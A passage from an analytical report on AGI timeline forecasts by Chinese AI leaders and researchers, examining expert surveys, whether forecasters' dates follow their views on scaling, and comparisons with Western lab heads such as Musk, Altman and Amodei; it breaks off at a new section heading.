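Like Zhang, Huang does not base his dates on self-improving AI. He called self-evolution feasible but uncontrollable, although he didn't want people to exaggerate the danger. He argued that AI and people might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food.

### Zhang Bo's three kinds of subject

The academician Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, gave no date for AGI when he closed the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's abridged translation, he said AI was changing from a tool into a "subject", something that acts in its own right, and distinguished three levels. Machines have already reached the first, where they act and carry out functions. At the second they would bear responsibility, which he considered technically very difficult. At the third they would have consciousness,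 which people fear most.

The AGI that Huang believes we have is roughly Zhang Bo's first level, and the self-aware AGI that he leaves open is the third. The second level is missing from Huang's account and from most definitions of AGI, although it matters for work. A system might diagnose illnesses better than nearly every doctor but be unable to take responsibility for a mistake, so a hospital would keep a person who could. Forecasters who define AGI by whether it can replace an employee would have to decide whether such a system counts as AGI.

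Zhang Bo advised people who run companies to concentrate on the first two levels. He also questioned whether machines should simply align with humans, who are greedy and deceptive as well as virtuous. His changed advice to students is the clearest sign of how he judges the pace of progress. He strongly opposed their starting businesses before large language models appeared, but now thinks the most outstanding ones should.

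### The longest estimate

Zhang Yaqin expects AGI in 15 to 20 years, which means by 2045 if he is counting from 2025. This is the longest estimate that has both a named speaker and a latest date. Robin Li and Liang Wenfeng allowed for later dates, but neither named a later year in which he expected AGI. 陈子帅 says many researchers expect AGI to take decades or even centuries, but doesn't name any of them. Surveys, such as the one by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are a better guide to such views.

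Zhang probably still holds the estimate, though he has not clearly restated it since 2025. In June 2026 he kept the same order, with digital intelligence well advanced, physical intelligence years away and biological intelligence further off, and said nothing to suggest the last stage had moved closer. His earliest date is 2029 or 2030, for informational intelligence. Huang thinks today's models have already passed the original Turing test, so whether Zhang's forecast comes true will depend on what he requires of the new version.

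## What do surveys of Chinese researchers show?

In 2016, AI researchers with an undergraduate degree from China expected machines to outperform people at every task in 28 years, while those with American degrees expected it to take 76. Later surveys have also found that researchers educated in Asia expect it sooner. But in at least one of these surveys, most of the Asian-educated researchers worked outside Asia. When two Beijing researchers polled students and scholars in China, most respondents did not expect "strong AI" before 2050.

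### Thirty years against seventy-four

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21 percent) replied. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder target than most of the thresholds that Chinese company heads use, because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper than workers.

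Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 10 percent after nine years and 50 percent after 45 years, in 2061. This doesn't mean that half the respondents expected HLMI by 2061. If half of a group were certain it would arrive within ten years and the other half were certain it would take a century, the average would reach 50 percent at ten years without showing the split.

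Calculated this way, the forecast was 30 years for respondents from Asia and 74 for those from North America. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict people's answers, but region did. After allowing for both, and for gender and the form of the question, a first degree from North America went with a wait almost three times as long as one from Asia:

e^1.05 ≈ 2.9

The samples behind these figures are small. Of the 352 respondents, about 31 percent (roughly 107 people) had studied in Asia and 25 percent (roughly 89) in North America. The Chinese group was probably around 50 people, judging by shares reported in a follow-up study. Some of them answered a question about jobs instead of the one about HLMI, so the 28-year figure comes from a few dozen researchers.

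The same groups also forecast when machines would be able to do particular jobs:

| Milestone | Asia, years from 2016 | North America, years from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 |
| Every job | 104 | 169 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |

The groups almost agreed about truck drivers and were furthest apart on the two broadest questions, by 44 years for machines doing every task better than people (HLMI) and by more than 60 years for machines doing every job. The Asian forecasts are inconsistent, however. HLMI would include doing AI research better than people, yet the forecast for AI researchers is 79 years later than the one for HLMI. It is also five years later than the forecast for every job, which is impossible because AI researcher is a job. The 30-year forecast for HLMI is therefore probably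 not a settled belief, and a different question would have produced a very different "Asian forecast".

### Where they studied and where they worked

Grace and colleagues assigned region by undergraduate institution, as a rough guide to country of origin, and noted that many of their Asian respondents were studying or working elsewhere. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give an idea of how many. In their 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, 39 percent of respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 12 percent of respondents worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there, more than two-thirds of the Asian-educated group had left:

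(39 − 12) ÷ 39 ≈ 69%

The 12 percent covers Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the rest of Asia as well as China. It is also based on the country where people did their undergraduate degree, which gives the wrong origin in up to 20 percent of cases, according to an estimate cited by Zhang and colleagues.

The "Chinese" forecast of 28 years comes from people who began their education in China, many of whom were probably working in American or European laboratories in 2016. This method would count a researcher like Yao Shunyu as Chinese even while he was at OpenAI, before he left for Tencent. It would not include an engineer at a Chinese company who had never published at either conference.

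### Did the gap last?

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used an easier threshold, human-level machine intelligence, which machines would reach when they could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 usable forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2060.

Respondents who had studied in Asia again gave shorter timelines than those who had studied in North America. The paper puts the difference at 49 percent, but the coefficient in its model of demographic factors is −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, which works out at about 38 percent:

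1 − e^(−0.472) ≈ 0.38

If a researcher educated in North America said 60 years, the model would predict about 37 for a similar researcher educated in Asia. This gap is much smaller than the one in 2016, and the evidence for it is weaker. Testing many variables at once will make some look significant by chance, and Zhang and colleagues say that none of their results would survive the usual correction for this. They ask anyone who cites the results to mention it.

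They also recontacted the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. Only 49 people's answers could be matched across the two surveys. Just 14 percent of those who replied the second time had studied in Asia, so the follow-up can't show whether Asian-educated researchers had changed their minds.

The next two rounds provide better evidence. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when they invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

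A gap can become much smaller and still be statistically significant, especially as samples grow. By 2023 the overall forecast was that HLMI would arrive in 24 years, which would be hard to reconcile with a 44-year difference between regions. The gap has probably narrowed in years, though the ratio between the regions' forecasts may have changed less.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, ran another round in 2024. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the rounds are very similar apart from a few new questions and more venues. Any regional figures from 2024 should therefore be comparable with those from 2023, but not with those from the 2019 survey, which used the easier threshold.

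### Every task or every job

Forecasts in the 2016 survey differed by 44 years between regions. They differed even more depending on whether the question was about tasks or jobs. The jobs version defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every job | Asian-educated against North American-educated |
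|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 30 years against 74 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060, easier threshold | No figure | About 38 percent shorter, weak evidence |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | Sooner |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | Sooner |

The forecasts for the two questions were 69 years apart in 2023 and 104 in 2022, though they should be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

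Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The order of the questions may be one reason. Respondents who got the version about jobs had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for all jobs. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Also, only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

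*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by its human researchers, offers the simpler explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question included the instruction to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, in which case the RAND explanation would be right about them even though it misdescribes the question.

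The threshold for human-level AI seems to affect researchers' forecasts less than it should. Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target in 2019 and got a forecast of 2060. When they applied their averaging method to the 2016 answers, which concerned every task, they got 2058. Researchers appear to have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and to give it under quite different definitions, unless a question makes them think about particular jobs.

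Even with the same definition, forecasts vary with how the question is asked. In 2023, half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. People with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but the first group's forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2040 (17 years) and the second group's in 2057 (34 years).

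The wording of the question also matters when reading the public statements. Interviewers and investors nearly always ask how long AGI will take, as they did with Liang Wenfeng, and that is closer to the wording that produces early dates. If someone had instead asked Zhang Yaqin for the probability of AGI by 2040, his answer might have implied a later date than his "15 to 20 years". Nobody has tested this on the speakers themselves, and people who have given the same figure for years may be less affected by the wording.

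### A survey of "strong AI" in China

Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed people in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, which they published in March, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founding director of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Kang Sun is a research fellow.

*Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, summarises the results of a survey of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields. Participants answered a question about 强人工智能, "strong AI", which Corvino and Li describe as a catch-all for artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence. Of the participants, 76 percent thought it could be achieved, but most thought this would not happen before 2050.

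Corvino and Li add that around 90 percent expected strong AI only "after 2120", which is almost certainly a mistake. "Not before 2050" would be a very odd way to describe that result, and about a quarter of the participants hadn't agreed that strong AI was achievable at all. The article has inconsistent figures elsewhere too. Its key findings put the share of students who want the government to regulate AI at 31 percent, but its results put it at 85.3 percent. The 2120 figure is therefore too unreliable to use in comparisons.

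The rest of the result seems to conflict with the 2016 survey, in which Chinese-educated researchers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2044. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since students at Chinese universities and published authors at American laboratories have different experience. The term "strong AI" is another likely cause. People would tend to give later dates for a category that includes superintelligence than for human-level AI, and some participants may have had in mind the philosophers' sense of the term, a machine with a real mind.

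The two surveys also treat sceptics differently. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers that eventually rises to 100 percent, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own curves. Zeng and Sun let people say that strong AI could not be achieved, and the 24 percent who didn't think it could be are a large group to leave out of a forecast.

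In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Exactly half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and about a third disagreed. Tsinghua students were less likely to agree than Peking students, although they said they knew more about AI. The question set no date, so students who agreed could have expected such AI in 2030 or in 2300.

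Eighty percent of these students thought AI would do more good than harm, but many of them evidently still doubted that it would match people. Their optimism about AI's benefits doesn't necessarily mean that they expect AGI soon, though it may be part of the reason why Asian-educated researchers give earlier dates.

### What carries over to 2026

The age of the surveys is probably their most serious limitation. The overall forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023. Opinion may well have shifted again, because reasoning models and agents that do long tasks both came later. Newer panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), track scientists, executives, economists and forecasters, so they are a poor substitute for a sample of Chinese researchers.

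The surveys give good reason to think that Chinese-educated researchers at the top international conferences expected human-level AI earlier than their American-educated colleagues, at least until 2023. They can't show what engineers at DeepSeek or Zhipu think now, or whether Tang Jie and Zhang Yaqin are typical of their field. Political caution may also have distorted answers inside China. Corvino and Li raise this possibility about their own poll, in which students submitted their WeChat IDs to receive payment, though a question about when machines will match people seems much less sensitive than one about government policy.

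To settle the matter, a survey would have to sample people by where they work now and ask the question in terms of both years and probabilities. It would also need to be in Chinese and define the threshold. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally and used "frontier AI" instead. Asking about 通用人工智能 (AGI) without defining it would be worse, because Chinese writers use the term loosely.

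## Do the dates follow each forecaster's view of scaling?

Forecasters who believe in scaling have reason to give earlier dates than those who doubt it. They think that larger language models will lead to AGI and that the remaining work is mostly buying chips, gathering data and building data centres, which companies can plan for. Doubters think an important piece is missing, so they have to add the time it will take to find it.

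The dates follow Chinese forecasters' views of scaling only loosely. Twelve forecasters have said enough to compare, and six of them either date AGI or say it already exists in some form. The other six give no date, and they include most of the people who trust scaling. All four who give a future date seem to think language models lack something, yet their dates range from 2026 to the 2040s.

### Sorting the forecasters

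A fair test has to place people by their view of the method without looking at their dates. Three categories cover the range:

- **Scaling suffices:** the scaling route will reach AGI by itself. The speaker names nothing that existing methods can't supply.
- **Scaling plus:** language models are the base, but the speaker names or clearly implies at least one missing ingredient, such as continual learning, a new architecture or experience of the physical world.
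- **Another route:** AGI needs a system that works on a different principle, with language models as a component at most.

Forecasters are classified by what they said around the time of the forecast, not by what their companies sell. Someone who sees no ceiling to scaling isn't placed under "scaling suffices" for that reason alone, because a model could keep improving for years and still lack an ability needed for AGI. Remarks about superintelligence don't count either, and anyone who hasn't discussed how to reach AGI is unclassified. A near date is within five years, and a distant date is more than ten years away.

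Two of the twelve spoke on a panel in Beijing in late March 2024, and *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) provides a machine-assisted translation. Zhang Hongjiang, a founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), said that people who expect scaling to hit its limits soon are not real practitioners. When the moderator asked about the view that large models are only one piece of the AGI puzzle, he replied that a philosopher must have said it. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, agreed that the limits of scaling were not yet in sight. He said researchers had found alternatives to the Transformer that looked good at small scale, but none had beaten it at large scale. He still suspected that large models could not reproduce some aspects of human intelligence.

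| Name | Role | Date of statement | Stated horizon | Implied date | Threshold for AGI | View of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Founder, Moonshot AI | January 2026 | None | None | None stated | Suffices |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, BAAI | March 2024 | None | None | None stated | Suffices |
| Eddie Wu | Head of Alibaba | September 2025 | None ("inevitable") | None | Human-like general cognitive abilities | Suffices |
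| Tang Jie | Founder, Zhipu | July 2026 | None | None | Discoveries on the level of relativity | Suffices, narrowly |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI | 2026 | Here "to a certain extent" | By 2026 | A wide variety of tasks, done as people do them | Suffices |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder, DeepSeek | July 2024 | 2, 5 or 10 years | 2026, 2029 or 2034 | None stated | Plus, tentatively |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder, DeepSeek | May 2026 | None | None | Must at least learn continually | Plus |
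| Robin Li | Head of Baidu | May 2024 | More than 10 years | After May 2034 | As smart as a human, sometimes smarter | Plus, by inference |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | March 2024 | Within 5 years, or not within "ten or twenty" | By 2029, or after 2034 or 2044 | Tasks people can define and score, or human imagination too | Plus |
| Zhang Yaqin | Institute dean, Tsinghua | June 2024 | 15–20 years | 2039–2044 | "New Turing test" in three fields | Plus |
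| Mu-ming Poo | Academic director, brain-science centre | 2025 | 5 years, for two fields to merge | 2030, not a date for AGI | None stated | Plus |
| Zhu Songchun | Institute director, Beijing | 2026 | Prototype already built | By 2026 | An agent that acts by itself and has human values | Another route |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu | September 2025 | Declined to give one | None | Asked about superintelligence | Unclassified |

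Some of these placements are judgement calls. Wu wants raw data from the physical world and models that teach themselves, but only for the stage after AGI, so he belongs with those who think scaling is enough to reach AGI. Moving him to another group wouldn't change the result of the test, since he gives no date.

### Three fits and a failure

The forecasts of Huang, Robin Li and Zhang Yaqin follow their views of scaling. Huang trusts the method behind language models and thinks AGI is partly here. Robin Li and Zhang Yaqin think something is missing and put AGI more than ten years away.

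Zhu Songchun rejects language models more firmly than anyone else in the table. According to Hannas and colleagues, he compares China's achievements with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Under the hypothesis, he should give the most distant date, but his institute says it has already built a prototype. The hypothesis leaves out people who doubt scaling but believe they are already building the right kind of system, and who therefore have no reason to expect a long wait.

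Liang's 2024 answer and Li Hang's could support either side. Liang's horizons range from two to ten years, while Li Hang gave one of under five years and another of more than ten or twenty. In total, three answers fit the hypothesis, one does not, and two could go either way. Two of the three fits are weak, so the hypothesis has less support than this count implies.

Huang's early date comes from a loose definition of AGI. When he considers a stricter one, a system with self-awareness, he leaves open whether AGI exists, although his opinion of the method is the same. Robin Li's remark that nobody knew how to reach human intelligence is the only reason to place him under "scaling plus". It is also one of his two reasons for the long horizon, so it can't be independent evidence of both his view and his date. Zhang Yaqin's evidence is clearer because he states his view of scaling separately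 from his dates. In his 2024 paper, he calls scaling one of the two core elements of large models, asks separately for new algorithms, and then gives dates.

None of the five people under "scaling suffices" gives a future date for AGI. Only Huang says anything about timing, and he thinks AGI has partly arrived. That leaves little evidence on the half of the hypothesis about when such people expect AGI.

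A statistic would not be meaningful here because the table has so few cases and includes only people who gave interviews or whose remarks were translated or leaked. An engineer who expects AGI in 2028 but never speaks in public couldn't appear in it.

### Liang, Poo and Robin Li

Liang Wenfeng told his investors in 2026 that he saw no ceiling to scaling, but he gave no date for AGI. Asked whether training on human data would cap a model at what humanity already knows, he pointed to AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move no human had seen. But in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he also says that AGI is "made up of many things", of which the model is one. He could therefore expect today's kind of model to keep improving with scale without knowing when somebody will find a way to make a model learn on the job.

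Mu-ming Poo favours brain-inspired research and gave a horizon of only five years for brain research and language models to merge. That was not a forecast of AGI; if it were, it would look like the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis. His view of scaling is also harder to classify than his profession suggests. Hannas and colleagues place him with Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, among scientists who think that contact with an environment will help language models grow toward general AI. The two men still want deep changes to these models. Language models grow by adding "more neurons, layers and connections", whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised regions. They think a biologically plausible method could improve or even replace backpropagation, the compute-intensive procedure that traces a model's errors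 back through the network to correct it.

Poo doubts that scaling is enough, but he expects the missing part to arrive by about 2030, so he could consistently expect AGI soon afterwards. A doubter's forecast depends on how long they think the missing part will take to find, which the scaling hypothesis doesn't address.

Robin Li's long horizon fits his own stated view of scaling. But he runs a company that sells language models, so a reader who grouped forecasters by their business would put him under "scaling suffices" and count his horizon as a mismatch. That change alone would reduce the number of forecasters who fit from three of four to two.

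### Does the threshold decide the date?

The rival explanation is that forecasters differ mainly in what they require of AGI, and that those who require physical skill expect it later. Part of this follows from logic, because a system can't pass a test that adds physical skill before it passes the same test without it. It is unclear how many years the physical requirement adds.

Zhang Yaqin's three horizons give the best measure, because the speaker, the day and the opinion of scaling are all the same. He dates AGI by the last of the three to arrive:

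max(2029, 2034, 2044) = 2044

The choice of threshold can therefore shift a single person's forecast by up to 15 years, nearly as much as the gap between the earliest and latest dates in the table.

Li Hang, on the Beijing panel, is a similar case. He mentioned that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought AGI might come within five years, and accepted this for a specific definition of AGI. He thought AI usually does well once people can define a task and score the machine's performance, but that it would not match the human ability to understand the world, daydream and imagine "within ten or twenty years". The obstacles he saw were not physical tasks such as picking up a cup but creativity, emotion and free will, which he called phenomena of life that machines can't treat as tasks. Zhang Hongjiang disagreed about emotion, arguing that it works like a reward function, the score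 that a system learns to maximise, and that a model with enough data might learn it.

The threshold for AGI explains differences in dates less well when comparing speakers. Zhu requires an agent that holds human values and acts in a physical world, even a simulated one, yet he says the first such agent already exists. Huang expects robots to match people at everyday work years before Zhang Yaqin does.

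Robin Li and Zhang Yaqin both think language models lack something, and Li's threshold, a computer as smart as a human, is close to Zhang's informational stage. Yet Li's earliest date is five years after Zhang's latest. Their thresholds and views of language models don't explain this gap, which may come from how soon each man expects the missing pieces. Zhang lists candidates, including world models, new forms of memory and systems that combine probabilities with fixed rules, and he predicts a major breakthrough in AI architecture within five years, while Li thought nobody knew how to reach AGI.

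This suggests a third explanation, that people who can name the missing piece and see work under way on it give dates, while people waiting for a discovery give only a minimum number of years or no estimate. Liang's 2026 comparison of the search to a lucky dip fits this explanation, as does Li's "more than ten years". But the explanation is based on the same few cases it explains, so testing it would require new forecasts.

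Some of the variation may be noise. Zhang's institute, 清华大学智能产业研究院, also hosts an undated text in which he says that true AGI "may" take ten or even twenty years. The text dates from 2024, because it mentions that he attended an AI safety dialogue in Beijing on 10 March "this year". In his June 2024 paper, he gives 15 to 20 years. The earliest dates in the two texts, 2034 and 2039, are as far apart as his and Robin Li's, with no visible change in his views.

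### People who changed their minds

A change in one person's view of scaling gives another test, because it should move that person's date.

Between 2024 and 2025, Zhang Yaqin became more doubtful about pre-training, yet his date for AGI barely moved. He had a reason to leave it alone. His 2025 editorial describes scaling as moving on to the computing power a model uses when it answers, and then to agents. He says that the cost of a unit of this computing falls to a tenth every year, while agents' abilities and the computing they need both grow tenfold. If both rates hold, the cost of running an agent stays level as its ability rises:

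10 × 1/10 = 1

He lost faith in one kind of scaling but gained it in another, so his overall view of scaling may not have changed.

The editorial also uses "AGI" in a different sense, to mean a general-purpose agent with real autonomy and adaptability. Zhang expects today's agents to become this eventually, but he gives no date there and doesn't mention biology. If that is what he means by AGI, his forecast for the 2040s is about something else.

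Tang Jie's view of scaling has changed more than Zhang's. In statements that Hannas and colleagues collected for their January 2025 study, he argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". He said scaling "still has a long way to go" but would not guarantee AGI, and that understanding how the brain works might offer better inspiration for reaching it. In January 2026 he wanted a new paradigm. By July he thought existing methods were gradually solving some of the problems that paradigm was meant to solve. He has steadily come to trust scaling more, so if dates follow views of scaling, his date for AGI should have moved closer. But he never gave a year, and in July he defined AGI by the relativity standard. A stricter definition could offset his greater confidence in scaling, so his case can't separate the two explanations.

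Huang Tiejun is the only forecaster whose date moved earlier as his trust in scaling grew. In the statements that Hannas and colleagues quote, he names three paths to general AI: information models that need big data and big computing, embodied models that learn by reinforcement, and emulation of the brain. He expected scaling to keep working but called language models "static emergence based on big data", and he thought general AI would require all three paths. By 2026 he was calling next-token prediction the path to AGI and saying that AGI partly existed. He may still favor combining the paths, since his academy now trains a single model on text, video and robot movements. His date is early mostly because he defines AGI more loosely than before.

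### The case for other routes

Hannas and colleagues call the method behind language models "big data, small task", the reverse of Zhu's slogan. A model is trained on trillions of tokens to do one simple task. They report that China's leading AI scientists are highly sceptical that this can produce general AI by itself.

Some critics of scaling want to add to language models, and others want to replace them. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed flaws that engineers might hope to repair, such as heavy use of data, weak logic and an inability to tell when the model is wrong. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, endorsed the view that the current technical route will not bring real intelligence, however ChatGPT develops. Zeng Yi, who ran the survey on strong AI, wants to build general AI from spiking neural networks, in which artificial cells send signals at particular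 moments, as nerve cells do. He thinks people can make truly meaningful AI only by mirroring the brain's structure and evolution. None of these critics gives a date for an alternative, so their views don't support the hypothesis that people who doubt scaling expect AGI later.

Published research is weaker evidence than the quotations. Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers with mainly Chinese authors, rejected 15 as off topic and chose 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the problems of language models. Their method can show that such work exists, but not how common it is. Some of the 24 papers try to improve language models, for instance by fine-tuning them more efficiently. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin co-wrote one on steering what a language model writes. Yang is about as close to the scaling route as anyone in the table, so working on a flaw in language models is poor evidence that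 a researcher wants a different path.

Other papers on the list take a different direction. Xu Bo co-wrote one on a brain-inspired algorithm that reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knew when it learns something new. Catastrophic forgetting is part of the continual-learning problem, which Liang says nobody has solved. If brain-inspired research solved that problem, "scaling plus" and brain-inspired AI would turn out to be the same route, as Poo expects.

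Official plans also give more weight to language models than to other approaches. In a May 2023 statement, Beijing's city government listed five tasks for general AI. Four concerned large models, and the fifth was to explore new paths such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. The fifth task looks like a hedge, and Hannas and colleagues compare it to China's early investment in solar panels, which led to its dominance of the world market. But solar panels already worked when Chinese companies began making them cheaply, whereas nobody has yet built general AI by one of these alternative paths.

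The most ambitious alternative is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In one, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local high-tech zone put AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In the other, a Peking University institute with Zhu as its chief scientist is building a "large-scale social simulator". One of its developers describes a virtual society of millions of people that combines many kinds of data to test the long-term effects of policies. Zhu says it could help to manage megacities, for example by monitoring how people move. The planners hope that AI will become more general as it learns from real activity, and that better AI will serve the city better.

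It is unclear how deployment would make the AI more general. A factory can supply a model with a constant stream of data, but the plan seems to need the continual learning that Liang lacks. Part of the Wuhan project also relies on scaling. The Institute of Automation's side uses Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model that its developers say has 100 billion parameters, so it counts as "scaling plus" under the rule above.

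Zhang Yaqin fits more than one category. A CSET commentary names him among top scientists who believe embodied AI is the approach most likely to reach an early form of AGI. In his 2024 paper, he says large models lead to AGI and will be the main route for ten years. The two views are compatible if he expects large models to be built into robots and cars.

### Can language models produce embodiment?

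Believers in language models reply that the models will produce physical skill and don't need to start with it. But one of Liang's investors wondered whether AI, which began with language, would have to go back and learn about the physical world, since life evolved for billions of years before humans began using language in the last hundred thousand years or so. Liang agreed that his company would end up in embodied AI, but he gave people's physical needs as the reason and didn't say that intelligence requires a body. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, and he leaves embodiment for self-improving AI to solve.

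On the Beijing panel, Zhang Hongjiang offered some evidence for a related claim, a video made by OpenAI's Sora of a jeep racing along a mountain road. The jeep kept to the right and followed the bends, rules that Sora had learned from video without anyone programming them. Zhang thought that a system able to understand the physical world could direct robots. Li Hang was more cautious, saying that Sora processed pixels without accurately understanding that one thing was a car and another a road, and that it did not yet work in three dimensions.

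A model that generates convincing video is also still far from controlling a robot hand reliably. An error too small to notice in a video can make a robot drop a cup, and Wang Xingxing of Unitree says this is where robots now fail. Liang's version of the reply avoids this problem but depends on self-improving AI, which he says must wait for continual learning.

The table can't show how this disagreement affects the dates. If AI researchers that never tire can solve robotics, physical skill might follow human-level desk work within a year or two, and requiring it for AGI would hardly change the date. If robots need decades of real experience, requiring it would make the date much later. Zhang Yaqin's view falls in between. His 2024 paper forecasts that agents will become highly capable of improving themselves, yet he puts physical intelligence five years after informational intelligence. A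 forecaster's view of scaling may therefore show up less in the date of AGI than in the gap between AGI with and without a body. Liang expects self-improving AI to close that gap, so his forecast would be a good test of this, but in 2026 he gave no year for either kind of AGI.

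## How do the dates compare with those of Western lab leaders?

In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Six weeks later Robin Li of Baidu said AGI was more than ten years away, which puts their forecasts at least eight years apart. The contrast between a sceptical Chinese leader and an optimistic American one is less clear in later comparisons. In most of them the Western speaker gives a date and his Chinese counterpart doesn't, and some Western forecasters are at least as cautious as Li.

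Forecasts on both sides move, so the comparison only works between statements made at about the same time.

### Robin Li and Elon Musk, spring 2024

Musk gave his forecast on 8 April 2024, in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024). He thought AI would probably exceed all humans within five years. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024) reports that his forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up.

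Li's threshold was lower, a computer as smart as a human and sometimes smarter. Thresholds this far apart would normally rule out subtracting one date from the other. Here they don't, because Musk has both the harder threshold and the earlier date. He must expect a machine that matches an ordinary person no later than one that beats the smartest. By Li's threshold, then, Musk's date is April 2026 at the latest and Li's is May 2034 at the earliest:

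2034 − 2026 = 8 years

The real gap may be much larger, since Li set no latest date.

Musk had only recently become this optimistic. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports that Musk had previously expected "full" AGI in 2029. That date was only five years from Li's earliest. Morris adds that Musk was trying to persuade investors to put billions of dollars into his AI company, xAI, and that his forecasts are often premature, especially about products he sells.

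The two-year period in Musk's forecast ended in April 2026. That month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the start-up investor Y Combinator that continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning were still unsolved problems in AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A machine with those gaps would hardly count as smarter than the smartest human, though Musk never said how to test this. Nobody can check Li's forecast before 2034.

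### Liang Wenfeng, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

In January 2024 Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", a phrase that NBC Bay Area quoted alongside Li's remarks. Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, was more specific in July 2024, when he answered "two, five, or ten years".

A year later, at the World Economic Forum's January 2025 meeting in Davos, Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, gave a much firmer forecast. He expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years, which means 2027 or 2028. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) repeats the remark from another outlet.

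Liang's three horizons give 2026, 2029 and 2034, so the shortest falls before Amodei's date and the longest about seven years after it. Liang named no threshold, while Amodei's is close to what many people call superintelligence, so a single gap in years between their forecasts would be meaningless. The widths of their ranges can still be compared, and Liang's dates span eight years, compared with one for Amodei's.

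### Zhang Peng and Altman, September 2025

The closest match in time and topic is between Altman and Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who spoke about a week apart about superintelligence and the year 2030. Even here, the gap between their forecasts can't be calculated, because Zhang declined to give a date.

Altman and Zhang may disagree less than the headlines suggested. Free Malaysia Today only paraphrases Altman's forecast, saying superintelligence "could" arrive by the end of the decade, whereas Zhang described what he thought likely. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 could accept both remarks, since they would think it could arrive by then but that AI will probably still be far behind people in many areas. Altman may have meant something stronger than the paraphrase conveys.

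The same report mentions that Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, speculated in 2024 that superintelligence could exist by 2035. His date is five years later than Altman's, though both men run companies that want customers and investors to believe in AI.

### Two conferences in January 2026

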